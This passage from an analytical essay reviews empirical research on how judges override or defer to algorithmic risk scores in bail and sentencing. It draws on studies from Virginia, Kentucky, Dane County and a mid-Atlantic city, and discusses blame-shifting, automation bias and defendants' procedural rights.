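The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, so the case carried little information about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the drop fell mainly on people whom the algorithm recommended releasing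 and on non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 points. The rate for white defendants fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Judges returned to normal within a few shifts, which is hard to explain if they had learned something real about risk.

This is good evidence for the half of Morin-Martel's proposed system that would warn judges when they are about to detain a low-risk defendant. Such a warning could help a defendant with a low score whose case happens to follow a frightening one.

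For defendants with the same score, the better judges also used money bail about 10 percentage points less often, and more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges put more weight on mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less on demographic facts such as race. Their use of treatment and supervision might reflect good judgement about who needs them, but it might also prevent misconduct. If so, part of these judges' advantage comes from helping defendants, and the study somewhat overstates how well they predict, though defendants would have at least as much reason to rely on them.

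### Overrides at sentencing

Judges have more good reasons to override a recommendation at sentencing, where the law also lets them consider blame, mercy and rehabilitation. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how judges in Virginia used this freedom. In 2002 the state began scoring people convicted of drug, theft and fraud felonies who faced jail or prison under its sentencing guidelines. It wanted to divert the lowest-risk 25 per cent to probation or another lighter punishment. If a person's score was low enough, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended "alternative punishment".

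The recommendation for diversion influenced judges, since people who only just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people who narrowly missed it. But judges diverted only 44 per cent of the people with a recommendation, and they also diverted 16 per cent of those without one.

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who had the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the guidelines. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones, whether or not diversion was recommended. They were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people. Among defendants with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white ones, a substantial gap given that 16 per cent of all high-scoring defendants were diverted. Among defendants with low scores,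 the racial difference was not statistically significant.

The leniency towards young people is unlikely to be a mistake about risk. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young people get high scores. It is also a traditional reason for mercy, because courts regard young offenders as less to blame and more likely to change. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 percentage points, so judges' overrides protected young people from most of the effect.

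The racial difference is much harder to defend, since race is not a reason for mercy. Judges might have known something about individual defendants' risk that differed by race. Stevenson and Doleac tested for this by building a second risk score from a wider set of recorded facts, and found no sign that it predicted the overrides. The test is partial because the second score could not capture anything judges learned only in the courtroom.

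The tool had no detectable effect on how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison, and no clear effect on reoffending. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to judges' other objectives. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac took in the 2019 version as a sign that judges did not find them useful. Another possible reason is that judges had nowhere to send the people they were advised to divert. In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan's study of Virginia's judges, strong majorities agreed that sentencing should take account of the risk of reoffending and said they lacked adequate alternatives to prison. Other judges disliked the idea of using risk scores, including one who paid little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics."

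Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges feel the same reluctance to jail young people at bail hearings. If so, researchers who study bail may mistake mercy for bad prediction. The worry is reasonable, but this reluctance probably does not explain the mid-Atlantic result. Angelova and colleagues repeated their comparison separately by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

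### Who gets the benefit of a lenient recommendation

Even with a low score, a defendant's release may depend heavily on which judge hears the case. The research organisation RAND studied this in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024). When the tool recommended release, 15 per cent of judges followed it less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed it more than 70 per cent of the time. The judge's area, age and previous occupation explained some of this variation, but the factors the researchers observed left half of it unexplained.

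Judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate, but the recidivism rates of the defendants assigned to each group did not differ. If the two groups saw similar defendants, the stricter judges jailed many people without measurably improving safety.

Anwar and colleagues found that judges often departed from the recommendations because they penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more heavily than the tool did. The tool's score typically reflects that history already, so a judge who adds a further penalty may be counting it twice. The mid-Atlantic judges did something similar with probation and parole, which were also already included in the scores. Both the better and the weaker judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than others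 with the same score.

In a study of bail in Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants whom the algorithm rated equally risky. Racial disparities can therefore arise even when the tool treats defendants identically. Anwar and colleagues found that racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more.

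The Virginia simulation is weak evidence for the opposite. If judges there had always followed the algorithm, Black defendants' chance of incarceration might have risen by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants'. That estimate was not robust, and it shrank when the simulation gave some low-risk defendants a short jail sentence instead of none. Both findings could be right. Black defendants in Virginia had higher scores on average, so a rule that attaches very different punishments to low and high scores will widen the gap between the groups. Whether such a rule is still an improvement depends on how unequally judges would treat the groups without it.

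### When judges say they use the scores

Interviews give some idea of why judges follow or override risk scores. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44 per cent of those assigned to pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. Most used the scores selectively rather than accepting or rejecting them across the board, and they often cited a lack of time as a reason for relying on them. One judge said that he normally tried to work out why a score was high, but that in a hurry he would open the file and go straight to the number. Another found very high and very low scores useful and the middle ones much less so.

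Judges tended to set a score aside when it clashed with their own view of the charge. One judge dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score came from a long criminal history. The same judge detained a defendant with a low score who had carried a gun with an extended magazine, and said in court that the charge outweighed the score. Either decision could be sensible. In the gun case, the tool did not consider the weapon, and the judge had reason to think it mattered. But judges deciding without a score are known to give the current charge too much weight, and overrides based on the charge are the most likely to reintroduce that error.

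Judges also face more pressure to detain than to release. The judges in Esthappan's study feared releasing someone who then hurt somebody, and some worried about seeing the decision in the next day's newspaper. They faced no similar scrutiny for detaining a person whom the tool rated low-risk. Judges who try to learn from experience will also hear mostly about the times they were too lenient, because there is no record of which detentions were needless.

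Judges may also overestimate how often they follow the tool. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79 per cent said their decisions always or often matched its recommendations. The RAND figures are much lower, although they cover only recommendations to release and may come from a different mix of courts. In Kentucky, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), release rates for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points after the tool became mandatory, but full compliance would have raised them by 37.

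### Why the algorithm did better in one city and worse in Dane County

The mid-Atlantic result seems to contradict the Dane County trial, in which following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioner's own decisions did. Much of the conflict disappears once we separate ranking people by risk from choosing a cutoff.

In the earlier example of 1,000 hypothetical defendants, 250 would be arrested again if released. A judge working alone jails 200 people, 80 of whom would have been arrested again. The table compares this judge with the same tool at two cut-offs.

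| Who decides | Jailed | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 200 | 120 | 170 | 290 |
| Tool, jailing the high band | 200 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Tool, jailing the high and middle bands | 500 | 310 | 60 | 370 |

The tool's predictions are the same in both rows, but the cut-off differs. At the judge's own release rate, the tool makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it ranks people by risk better than the judge does. With the stricter cut-off, it makes 80 more errors than the judge. Someone would then prefer the tool only if they thought a false negative was at least 1.7 times as bad as a false positive.

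Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cut-off to match each judge, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked people. The Dane County comparison also tested the county's harsher cut-offs. A court could accept both results by keeping a tool that ranks people well and rewriting the grid that turns its scores into recommendations.

Other differences between the studies matter too. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local cases and updated it several times, and its scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a machine-learning model. The PSA is a national tool that seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County. The studies also count the same decision differently. If a defendant pays $500 in cash bail and goes home, the Dane County analysis counts this as a restriction, while Angelova and colleagues count it as a release.

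The judges may have differed too. Dane County's results come almost entirely from one commissioner, who might have been as good as the best 10 per cent of judges in the mid-Atlantic city. He also heard a prosecutor and a public defender argue each case, while the mid-Atlantic judges had usually decided before the hearing, and the prosecutor was almost never present. Hearing both sides may have given him useful information that the other judges lacked, but no study has compared the same judges with and without such arguments.

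### What an override claims about the judge

When judges override a prediction, they imply that they know something about the defendant that the algorithm missed. Rich trustworthiness depends on accurate signals, so this needs to be true most of the time. If the estimates for the mid-Atlantic city are right, most judges there misjudged where their own knowledge would help, and a defendant who took an override as a sign of special insight would usually have been misled.

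This supports Morin-Martel's premise that judges often don't recognise how badly they predict, but it also raises a problem for his conclusion. He argues that judges acknowledge a limit on their competence by using an algorithm, yet these judges saw the scores and overrode them anyway. They did pay some attention to the algorithm, because release rates fell by about 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. But having the tool was not enough for them to recognise when they shouldn't override it. A judge signals a limit more convincingly by overriding the scores only for a specific reason than by agreeing to receive them.

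A court could require every judge to follow the algorithm's ranking. That would probably have improved predictions for most of the judges in this study, but it would have discarded the best judges' knowledge and hidden their skill at overriding the algorithm. These judges are hard to identify because they override as often as their colleagues and have about as much experience. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who override well more reliably than they could identify any particular one.

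Judges sometimes overrule the algorithm even though they accept its prediction. A Virginia judge who spares a 19-year-old from prison may agree that the risk is high but think that the defendant's age matters more. Evidence that judges predict badly counts against the decision only if the judge made it because the young man seemed unlikely to reoffend, when his record and age suggest that he probably will. Researchers cannot easily tell from court records which reason a judge had, and neither can the defendant unless the judge explains it.

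## When judges defer to the algorithm

A judge who follows an algorithm's recommendation may simply agree with it. The Dane County commissioner made the recommended decision about 70 per cent of the time, but having the printout raised that rate by only 5.6 percentage points, so in most cases he would have made the same decision without it. Raji and Liu account for this in their model, where the chance that a judge follows a recommendation because it was given cannot exceed the rate at which the judge and the algorithm agree.

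Judges defer to an algorithm when they give its output more weight than its information warrants. A judge can be right to change a decision because of a score. If the score reflects three missed court dates that nobody had mentioned, the judge should take them into account. Court records don't show how much weight a judge gave the score, so researchers have to look for situations in which deference and sensible learning would lead to different decisions.

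### Three routes to deference

Automation bias includes failing to check automated advice before accepting it. Suppose a clerk enters another man's missed court dates, and the tool gives a defendant a 6 instead of a 2. The correct record is in the file on the judge's desk, but a judge with automation bias accepts the 6 without looking. Researchers could test for this by planting such errors and counting how many judges catch them. Fewer judges should catch them when busy, since research on automation bias in other fields has found that workload affects how people respond to automated advice. One judge in Esthappan's study went straight to the number when he was in a hurry. This may be an example of automation bias, although nobody knows whether any of the numbers were wrong.

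Anchoring can affect even a judge who checks everything. The judge starts from the number, thinks about the case, and reaches a decision too close to that number. The clearest evidence comes from numbers that contain no information. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich and colleagues had legal professionals throw loaded dice before proposing a sentence, and those who threw a higher number proposed a longer one. In a 2012 study of real court cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines, Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl found that sentences shifted with the mistaken recommendations. Anchoring could explain this, but so could judges not checking the arithmetic or wanting an official figure to cite.

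*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found that their judgments shifted systematically towards an AI system's predictions, and more so under time pressure. Pathologists who reported more professional experience relied on the system less, which protected them from its errors but may also have led them to underuse accurate advice. The effect of time pressure is worrying because bail judges often have only minutes per case, though reading tissue samples is a rather different job.

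A judge may follow a recommendation for protection from blame, since someone else will share the criticism if the case goes wrong. The judge's own estimate of the risk doesn't have to change. If this explanation is right, a new recommendation will change decisions even when it tells the judge nothing new. The effect should be larger for judges who have to face voters, and it should disappear if nobody else could ever find out what the recommendation was. In 2011, Kentucky's legislature unintentionally created something close to a test of the main prediction.

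### Kentucky adds a recommendation to a score judges already had

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. From March 2011 it used a checklist of twelve questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the questions and their points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. For example, a defendant with another case pending (7 points), a misdemeanour conviction (2), a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2) and no verified local address of at least a year (2) would score 13, or moderate risk. If the defendant also had no verified means of support, the total would be 14, or high risk.

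A pretrial officer called a judge within 24 hours of the booking and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk". The legislature wanted to shrink the jail population. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32 per cent. To match what judges were already doing, the cut-off for recommending release would have had to be 4 points instead of 14.

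Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Officers calculated risk the same way before and after the law, so if recommendations only inform judges about risk, the law should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level. If recommendations also change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, release without money bail should have become more common at low and moderate risk and stayed the same at high risk.

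Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests. The rate of release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

The more careful comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off score of 14. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. The recommendation was only part of the reason, because judges were also told that one group was "moderate" risk and the other "high", and people just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. But both of those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier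 gap leaves 6.2 points. This is an increase of nearly 40 per cent, since only 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail.

Some of the 6.2 points may come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time, because officers had been free to leave it out of the call until the law required it. Albright estimated how common this was by looking at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap at that cut-off was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If judges responded to the labels in the same way throughout, they were already using them in about 80 per cent of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). New attention to the labels can then explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation itself would account for 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

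That range allows for uncertainty about the labels but not for chance. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 was not statistically significant, so the figure of 80 per cent is rough. A separate check is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on this arithmetic. It looks at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had a score of 0, with no missed dates, no convictions and no pending case. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, even without a label. Before the law, judges released 66 per cent of them without money bail, and the recommendation raised this by about 15 percentage points.

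McKay's figure of 50 per cent for defendants near the cut-off comes from an earlier version of the study. The abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* still gives 30 to 40 per cent in what appears to be its newest version.

Judges treated a score of 5 quite differently from a score of 6, although they were told only the labels and not the scores. A judge who knew only that a defendant was "moderate" had good reason to assume a typical moderate risk, so the difference could be a sensible response to a crude label rather than evidence of anchoring.

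### How sharing the blame can change a decision

Suppose a judge considers a release that goes wrong 4 times as bad for them personally as jailing someone. The judge then releases defendants whose risk is below 1 in 4, or 25 per cent. If the legislature recommends release, the judge expects it to take some of the criticism if the release goes wrong, so that outcome becomes only 3 times as bad for the judge as jailing someone. The cut-off rises to 33 per cent. The judge now releases a defendant with a 30 per cent risk, whom they would have jailed without the recommendation, even though their estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

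The middle band in the earlier example of 1,000 defendants has exactly this risk. A judge who had been jailing both the high and middle bands would now release all 300 people in the middle band, despite learning nothing new about them.

Albright's model has the same form, but the judge's loss from being strict varies instead of being fixed at 1. It equals the chance that the defendant cannot pay bail, multiplied by the judge's loss from having someone in jail. The model also assumes that judges care only about their reputations. This is surely too cynical, but the result requires only that some judges care somewhat about their reputations.

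A recommendation to detain should have the opposite effect. If releasing someone against official advice raised the weight of a bad outcome from 4 to 5, the cut-off would fall to 20 per cent.

The evidence that blame is the cause in Kentucky is mostly anecdotal. Albright mentions judges in New York City who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law required it. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics complained that the bail did not match the risk assessment. A school therapist described the same pressure: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk". These stories make the explanation believable, but New York's judges were talking about a binding law, and neither the district attorney nor the therapist is a judge.

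Other explanations fit the Kentucky numbers too. Some judges may have changed their decisions because they think elected lawmakers are entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear. Having to give a reason, even a two-word one, also makes overriding a recommendation slightly more trouble than following it. The newest abstract is worded more broadly than the 2025 version, which seems wise. It attributes the results to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" without mentioning liability. One could test whether blame matters by checking whether judges with more to fear from voters respond differently. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, judges in both Kentucky and Virginia vary tremendously in how closely they follow recommendations, but that could have many causes.

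The result would also be less troubling if judges followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature. Kentucky's recommendation included a policy about how much risk to accept, and a judge who adopts a lawful policy is not necessarily trusting an algorithm too much. The study shows that the recommendation changed decisions for reasons other than its information about the defendant, but it does not show whether the judges were wrong to change their decisions.

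Albright found one similar case outside the courts, in David Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The agency's risk tool used to recommend releasing some detainees, and release rates fell by half after the agency removed those recommendations. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman could not tell how much of the fall was due to removing the recommendations.

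### Recommendations as defaults

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give a more general model in which the recommended action becomes the default, and a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if they made it by departing from that default. They offer two possible reasons. Departures may trigger audits or a backlash, as in Kentucky. The reason may also be psychological, since people feel losses more sharply than gains and may measure both from the algorithm's recommendation.

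Let *c*₁ be the cost of a needless detention and *c*₂ the cost of a release that goes wrong. Without a recommendation, the best rule is to release whenever the risk is no higher than

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

A recommendation to release raises *c*₁, because the judge would feel worse about a needless detention. A recommendation to detain raises *c*₂. In the table, *c*₁ starts at 1 and *c*₂ at 3.

| Recommendation | Cost of needless detention | Cost of a release that goes wrong | Highest risk the judge will release |
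|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Release | 1.5 | 3 | 33% |
| Detain | 1 | 4 | 20% |

Suppose the recommendation is detention, but the defendant's employer has come to court and promised to drive him to every hearing. After considering everything, including the recommendation, the judge puts the risk at 22 per cent. The judge would ordinarily release a defendant at that risk, but jails this one because detention was recommended. The judge had information that the algorithm lacked and used it properly to estimate the risk, but did not act on it. McLaughlin and Spiess show that decisions get worse on average for this reason, even if the algorithm is accurate and the judge understands it perfectly.

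The model treats the two recommendations alike, but at a bail hearing a recommendation to detain probably influences judges more than a recommendation to release. Needless detentions rarely come to light, so a judge who ignores a recommendation to release has little to fear. In the mid-Atlantic study, release rates dropped where the recommendation changed to detention, which is consistent with a strong influence. But the score changed at the same point and could also explain the drop, and nobody has run Kentucky's test with a recommendation to detain.

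McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should less often recommend whichever option distorts judges' decisions more, and should give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Without a recommendation, the judge has less information but can decide without a default to depart from.

### How long the effect lasted

Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, had studied the same Kentucky law before Albright, using more than a million criminal cases. Stevenson measured the combined effect of all the law's changes, over a longer period than Albright did. Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Many defendants who had to pay bail before the law would have paid it and gone home, which helps explain the small rise. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

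The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Albright's data end in mid-2013, so the estimate of 30 to 40 per cent covers the first two years.

The fading fits poorly with the idea that judges become steadily more dependent on a machine. It is better explained by judges' fear of blame. When a law is new and getting attention, a judge can plausibly tell reporters that the legislature wanted these people released. A few years later the public may have forgotten the law, and the judge would again take the blame alone. But nobody has tested this explanation, and Kentucky also replaced its risk tool in 2013, which makes the early and later years harder to compare.

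The effect of the law on racial disparities is disputed. A law journal article, *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, reports that after the law, moderate-risk Black defendants were less likely to be released than white defendants at the same risk level, a difference not seen before. If so, judges were more willing to use the recommendation as cover for releasing white defendants than Black defendants. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for trends that differed across the state. Both findings could be true, because a gap at one risk level need not change the overall gap in detention.

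### Experiments on advice

Most experiments on risk advice have used members of the public, including the two laboratory experiments described earlier, by Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi (2019) and by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019). Advice had only modest effects in both, so participants do not seem to have accepted it blindly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the advice in Green and Chen's experiment reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, although its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

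McLaughlin and Spiess cite a later experiment by Green and Chen, published in 2021 and also with lay participants, as evidence that risk scores can make people too sensitive to risk, at the expense of other things that matter to the decision. This can happen even when people estimate the risk correctly. For example, a judge may already believe that the defendant who is the only carer for two small children has a 40 per cent chance of missing court. Seeing "40 per cent" printed at the top of the page may leave that belief unchanged but still lead the judge to give the children less thought. An accurate score does not prevent this, and a study that counts only arrests and missed court dates would not detect it.

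These experiments provide little evidence about protection from blame as a reason to defer, because their anonymous participants had no careers to protect. Lay people also lack the professional experience that seemed to make pathologists less dependent on advice.

In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2019), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan had judges read about a hypothetical defendant who was either fairly well off or fairly poor, with or without a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to choose incarceration for the richer defendant and more likely to choose it for the poorer one. If they had been deferring to the score, their decisions would have moved in the same direction for both. They seem to have read the same information as reassurance in one case and as a warning in the other. These were written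 scenarios about sentencing, so the result may not apply to bail hearings. But it suggests that measuring how often judges follow a tool overall could miss which defendants they follow it against.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with judges, which tested JudgeGPT, a language-model assistant for legal research and drafting. The experiment randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the third got only the general course. A district with a typical share of judges who had both JudgeGPT and the specific training resolved about 6 per cent more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The training also steered judges away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify, and towards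 tasks such as improving a text. This is encouraging evidence that training can change how judges use AI. But JudgeGPT does not predict what defendants will do, and appeal rates cannot show whether a judge accepted a wrong answer in a particular case.

### Do frequent overrides rule out deference?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should calm the fear, common among lawyers, that these tools cause automation bias. They note that the Dane County trial found no change in errors, that judges often override the tools, and that the influence of Virginia's scores seemed to shrink over time. This fairly describes the average judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges would have done better by following the algorithm more.

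An average override rate can still hide a failure to catch the tool's errors. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and overrides the tool in 300 of them, nearly always because the charge is serious. In another 50 cases, the score rests on a clerical error that the file would have revealed, and the judge follows the score in 45 of them. The judge's override rate of about 30 per cent suggests independence, even though the judge missed nine out of ten errors. The court studies in the review did not plant errors or look for cases like these 50. They make it unlikely that judges accept everything a tool produces, but they can't rule out automation bias when the score is wrong, which is when it would do the most harm.

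A trial that finds no overall change in errors has a similar limitation. The Dane County commissioner responded to both high and low scores. He may have been right to respond to both, or he may have trusted one kind of score too much. But he also routinely questioned the lawyers about the printout, which is the opposite of automation bias.

The review discusses neither of the Kentucky studies, which are the best evidence that judges can often override recommendations and still defer to them. After the law, about 46 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released without money bail, so judges were still going against the recommendation in more than half of these cases. Yet the recommendation had changed thousands of decisions without giving judges much new information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are probably right that judges do not treat these tools as a substitute for thinking,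 but their argument does not cover judges who think carefully about the case and then about who will take the blame.

### What a warning would do

Morin-Martel's judge assistance system would give no warning in most cases, which is close to what McLaughlin and Spiess recommend. When it did give one, however, the judge would be under considerable pressure to defer. The warning would contradict what the judge was about to do, and if the court kept a record, anyone could later discover that the judge had ignored it.

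That pressure would mostly favour detention. In the earlier example, the system produced 80 warnings about releases and 30 about detentions. A judge who reversed half of each would detain 40 more people and release 15 more, a net increase of 25 detentions. A judge worried about blame might reverse 60 of the planned releases but only 10 of the planned detentions, because nobody is likely to complain about a needless detention. The same warnings would then lead to a net increase of 50 detentions.

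Warnings about low-risk detentions could still do some good through the same mechanism. A judge might want to release a man with a clean record who faces a frightening charge, but fear the headlines if he hurt someone. An official record that his risk was low would make releasing him easier. A judge who already took the defendant's reliance seriously but lacked the nerve to act on it would then be free to do what the defendant was counting on. The record would not make a judge who cares only about headlines trustworthy in Jones's sense.

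## Judicial discretion, reasons and the defendant's hearing

Some critics would object to risk scores even if judges gave them the weight their accuracy justified. They fear that advice can lead judges to put less thought into the person in front of them, even though judges keep the power to decide. Judicial discretion is the judge's legal freedom to weigh the circumstances of a case and choose among permitted outcomes, and it helps defendants only if judges use it. On this view, a court owes defendants a decision about their own case, reasons they can contest, and a hearing that can change the outcome, none of which an accurate score guarantees.

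### A decision about this defendant

Eric Loomis argued in his 2016 appeal to Wisconsin's Supreme Court that COMPAS could show only how people like him had behaved, so a judge who used it had not sentenced him as an individual. All risk scores are based on groups in this way. Many defendants with a PSA score of 5, for example, would cause no trouble if released.

The usual reply is that judges generalise too. A judge who thinks a man with no fixed address may not return to court is relying on what other people with no fixed address have done. Nobody can estimate what one person will do without some idea of what other people do. The weaker mid-Atlantic judges were also relying on a statistical generalisation, and a poor one, when they were reluctant to release people with no telephone.

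This reply is right about prediction but doesn't fully answer the complaint. A judge can start from a generalisation and drop it on learning that the defendant is staying with his sister, who has come to court to confirm it. The PSA has no input for that information. Individual judgment is probably best understood as a willingness to consider anything relevant about the person, and a judge who sees a score can still have that willingness. A judge who considers nothing further after seeing the score lacks it, as does one who considers nothing beyond the charge.

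Some generalisations also seem unfair even when they are accurate. Defendants can't control their age, though most could have avoided missing a court date. In the earlier example, being 22 raised the defendant's new-arrest score from 4 to 5. Leaving age out would make the predictions worse, and the judge knows the defendant's age anyway. But a judge who thinks youth should not count against someone needs to see how many points it added, which is possible with the PSA but not with COMPAS.

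Judges deciding without a tool don't reliably give defendants individual attention either. The RAND study found that some judges released far more defendants than others. A defendant whose freedom depends on which judge is on duty gets little benefit from individual judgment, though critics could fairly answer that a tool might make judges agree on the wrong decision.

### Reasons a defendant can answer

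Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires courts to give reasons for their judgments and to disclose the relevant documents they hold. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, no case law yet clarifies what these requirements mean for AI that assists judges. They describe two kinds of value in letting people contest such a system. Objections can correct errors, and answering them shows respect for the person who raised them, even if the result stays the same.

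An explanation has to be specific to be of much use to a defendant. It has to cover how the system produced his score, and not just how the system usually works and how well it performed in tests. A defendant can do little with the fact that a tool has an AUC of 0.7, but if he learns that his score includes two missed court dates, he can object that he was in hospital for one of them. The PSA's list of points is a complete specific explanation of its score.

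For a more complex algorithm, the explanation may be only a plausible approximation. Morin-Martel proposes using a second algorithm to list the factors that seemed to drive a prediction. Suppose the list puts a missed court date first, and the defence lawyer proves that someone else missed it. The court corrects the record and runs the prediction again, but the predicted risk hardly falls, because the algorithm was mostly responding to a combination of age and charge.

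Metikoš and van Domselaar ask whether courts should prefer systems that people can interpret, even if they are somewhat less accurate. The loss of accuracy seems to vary. In New York, the large set of decision trees did significantly better than a simpler regression, but in the mid-Atlantic city, simple scores predicted almost as well as a machine-learning model. A court in that city's position would lose very little accuracy by choosing the tool that a defence lawyer can check.

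Judges' own reasons can also be uninformative or inaccurate. Kentucky's judges could override a recommendation by saying "flight risk", and other research found that judges who believed they weighed many factors mostly followed the prosecutor. A printed score may give the defence more to challenge than a judge's unexplained impression. But the defence lawyer has to see the score before the decision, and the judge has to explain what difference it made.

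### A hearing that can still change the outcome

The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided before the hearing began, so taking the scores away would not give those defendants a meaningful voice. In Dane County, by contrast, the commissioner's questions about the printout gave the lawyers something specific to answer.

If a tool were so accurate that nothing a defendant said was likely to improve its prediction, a busy judge might stop listening. This would be a mistake, because much of what comes out at a hearing, such as what jail would do to the defendant's family, is relevant to the decision even though it doesn't change the prediction. The defendant's chance to speak is only a formality unless the judge is willing to act on such facts even when the risk score is high.

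### Predicting the judge and predicting the defendant

The most developed argument against using predictions in individual cases comes from Bex and Prakken (2021), two researchers in AI and law. In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, they argue that a prediction can help a judge decide a case only through the legal justification that comes with it. Their argument concerns programs that predict how a court will rule, one of which correctly predicted 70 per cent of US Supreme Court decisions from facts unrelated to the merits, such as the kind of case and the lower court it came from. They explicitly exclude tools that estimate the risk of reoffending.

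Suppose such a program predicts that a claimant will lose, and 80 per cent of its past predictions of a loss were right. Bex and Prakken think the judge would be mistaken to conclude that there is an 80 per cent chance that a competent colleague would reject the claim, and that only special circumstances could justify granting it. The 80 per cent comes from old cases, and it applies to new ones only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the program's earlier predictions were based on the right reasons.

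Even if a program's accuracy figure is correct, it describes a class of cases, and the judge knows much more about the case at hand. Bex and Prakken compare the problem to drawing a ball from an urn in which 80 per cent of the balls are red and the rest are blue. With no other information, you should be 80 per cent confident of drawing a red ball. But if you know that someone put the red balls in first and the blue ones on top, without mixing them, it would be irrational to remain 80 per cent confident that a ball from the top is red. Similarly, the program might be right in every easy case and often wrong in hard ones. To find out which kind of case this is, the judge has to think through the details, and by then no longer needs the prediction.

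They also reject a comparison with medicine. An oncologist and an algorithm both assess whether a patient has skin cancer, and a microscope can show which was right. A judge decides a case, while the program predicts what judges do, so it makes no sense to ask which performs better. If courts have been deciding a type of case wrongly, a program that predicts another wrong decision counts as accurate. Judges should therefore ignore its success rate and consider only the legal reasons it gives, much as they would an article in a law journal.

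The argument about medicine does not carry over to risk scores. Under bail law, the judge estimates whether a defendant will return to court, which is a question of fact. The tool estimates the same thing, so later events can show which was more accurate, at least for defendants who were released. The tool's accuracy record is therefore relevant to a bail judge, even though a verdict-predicting program's record may not be.

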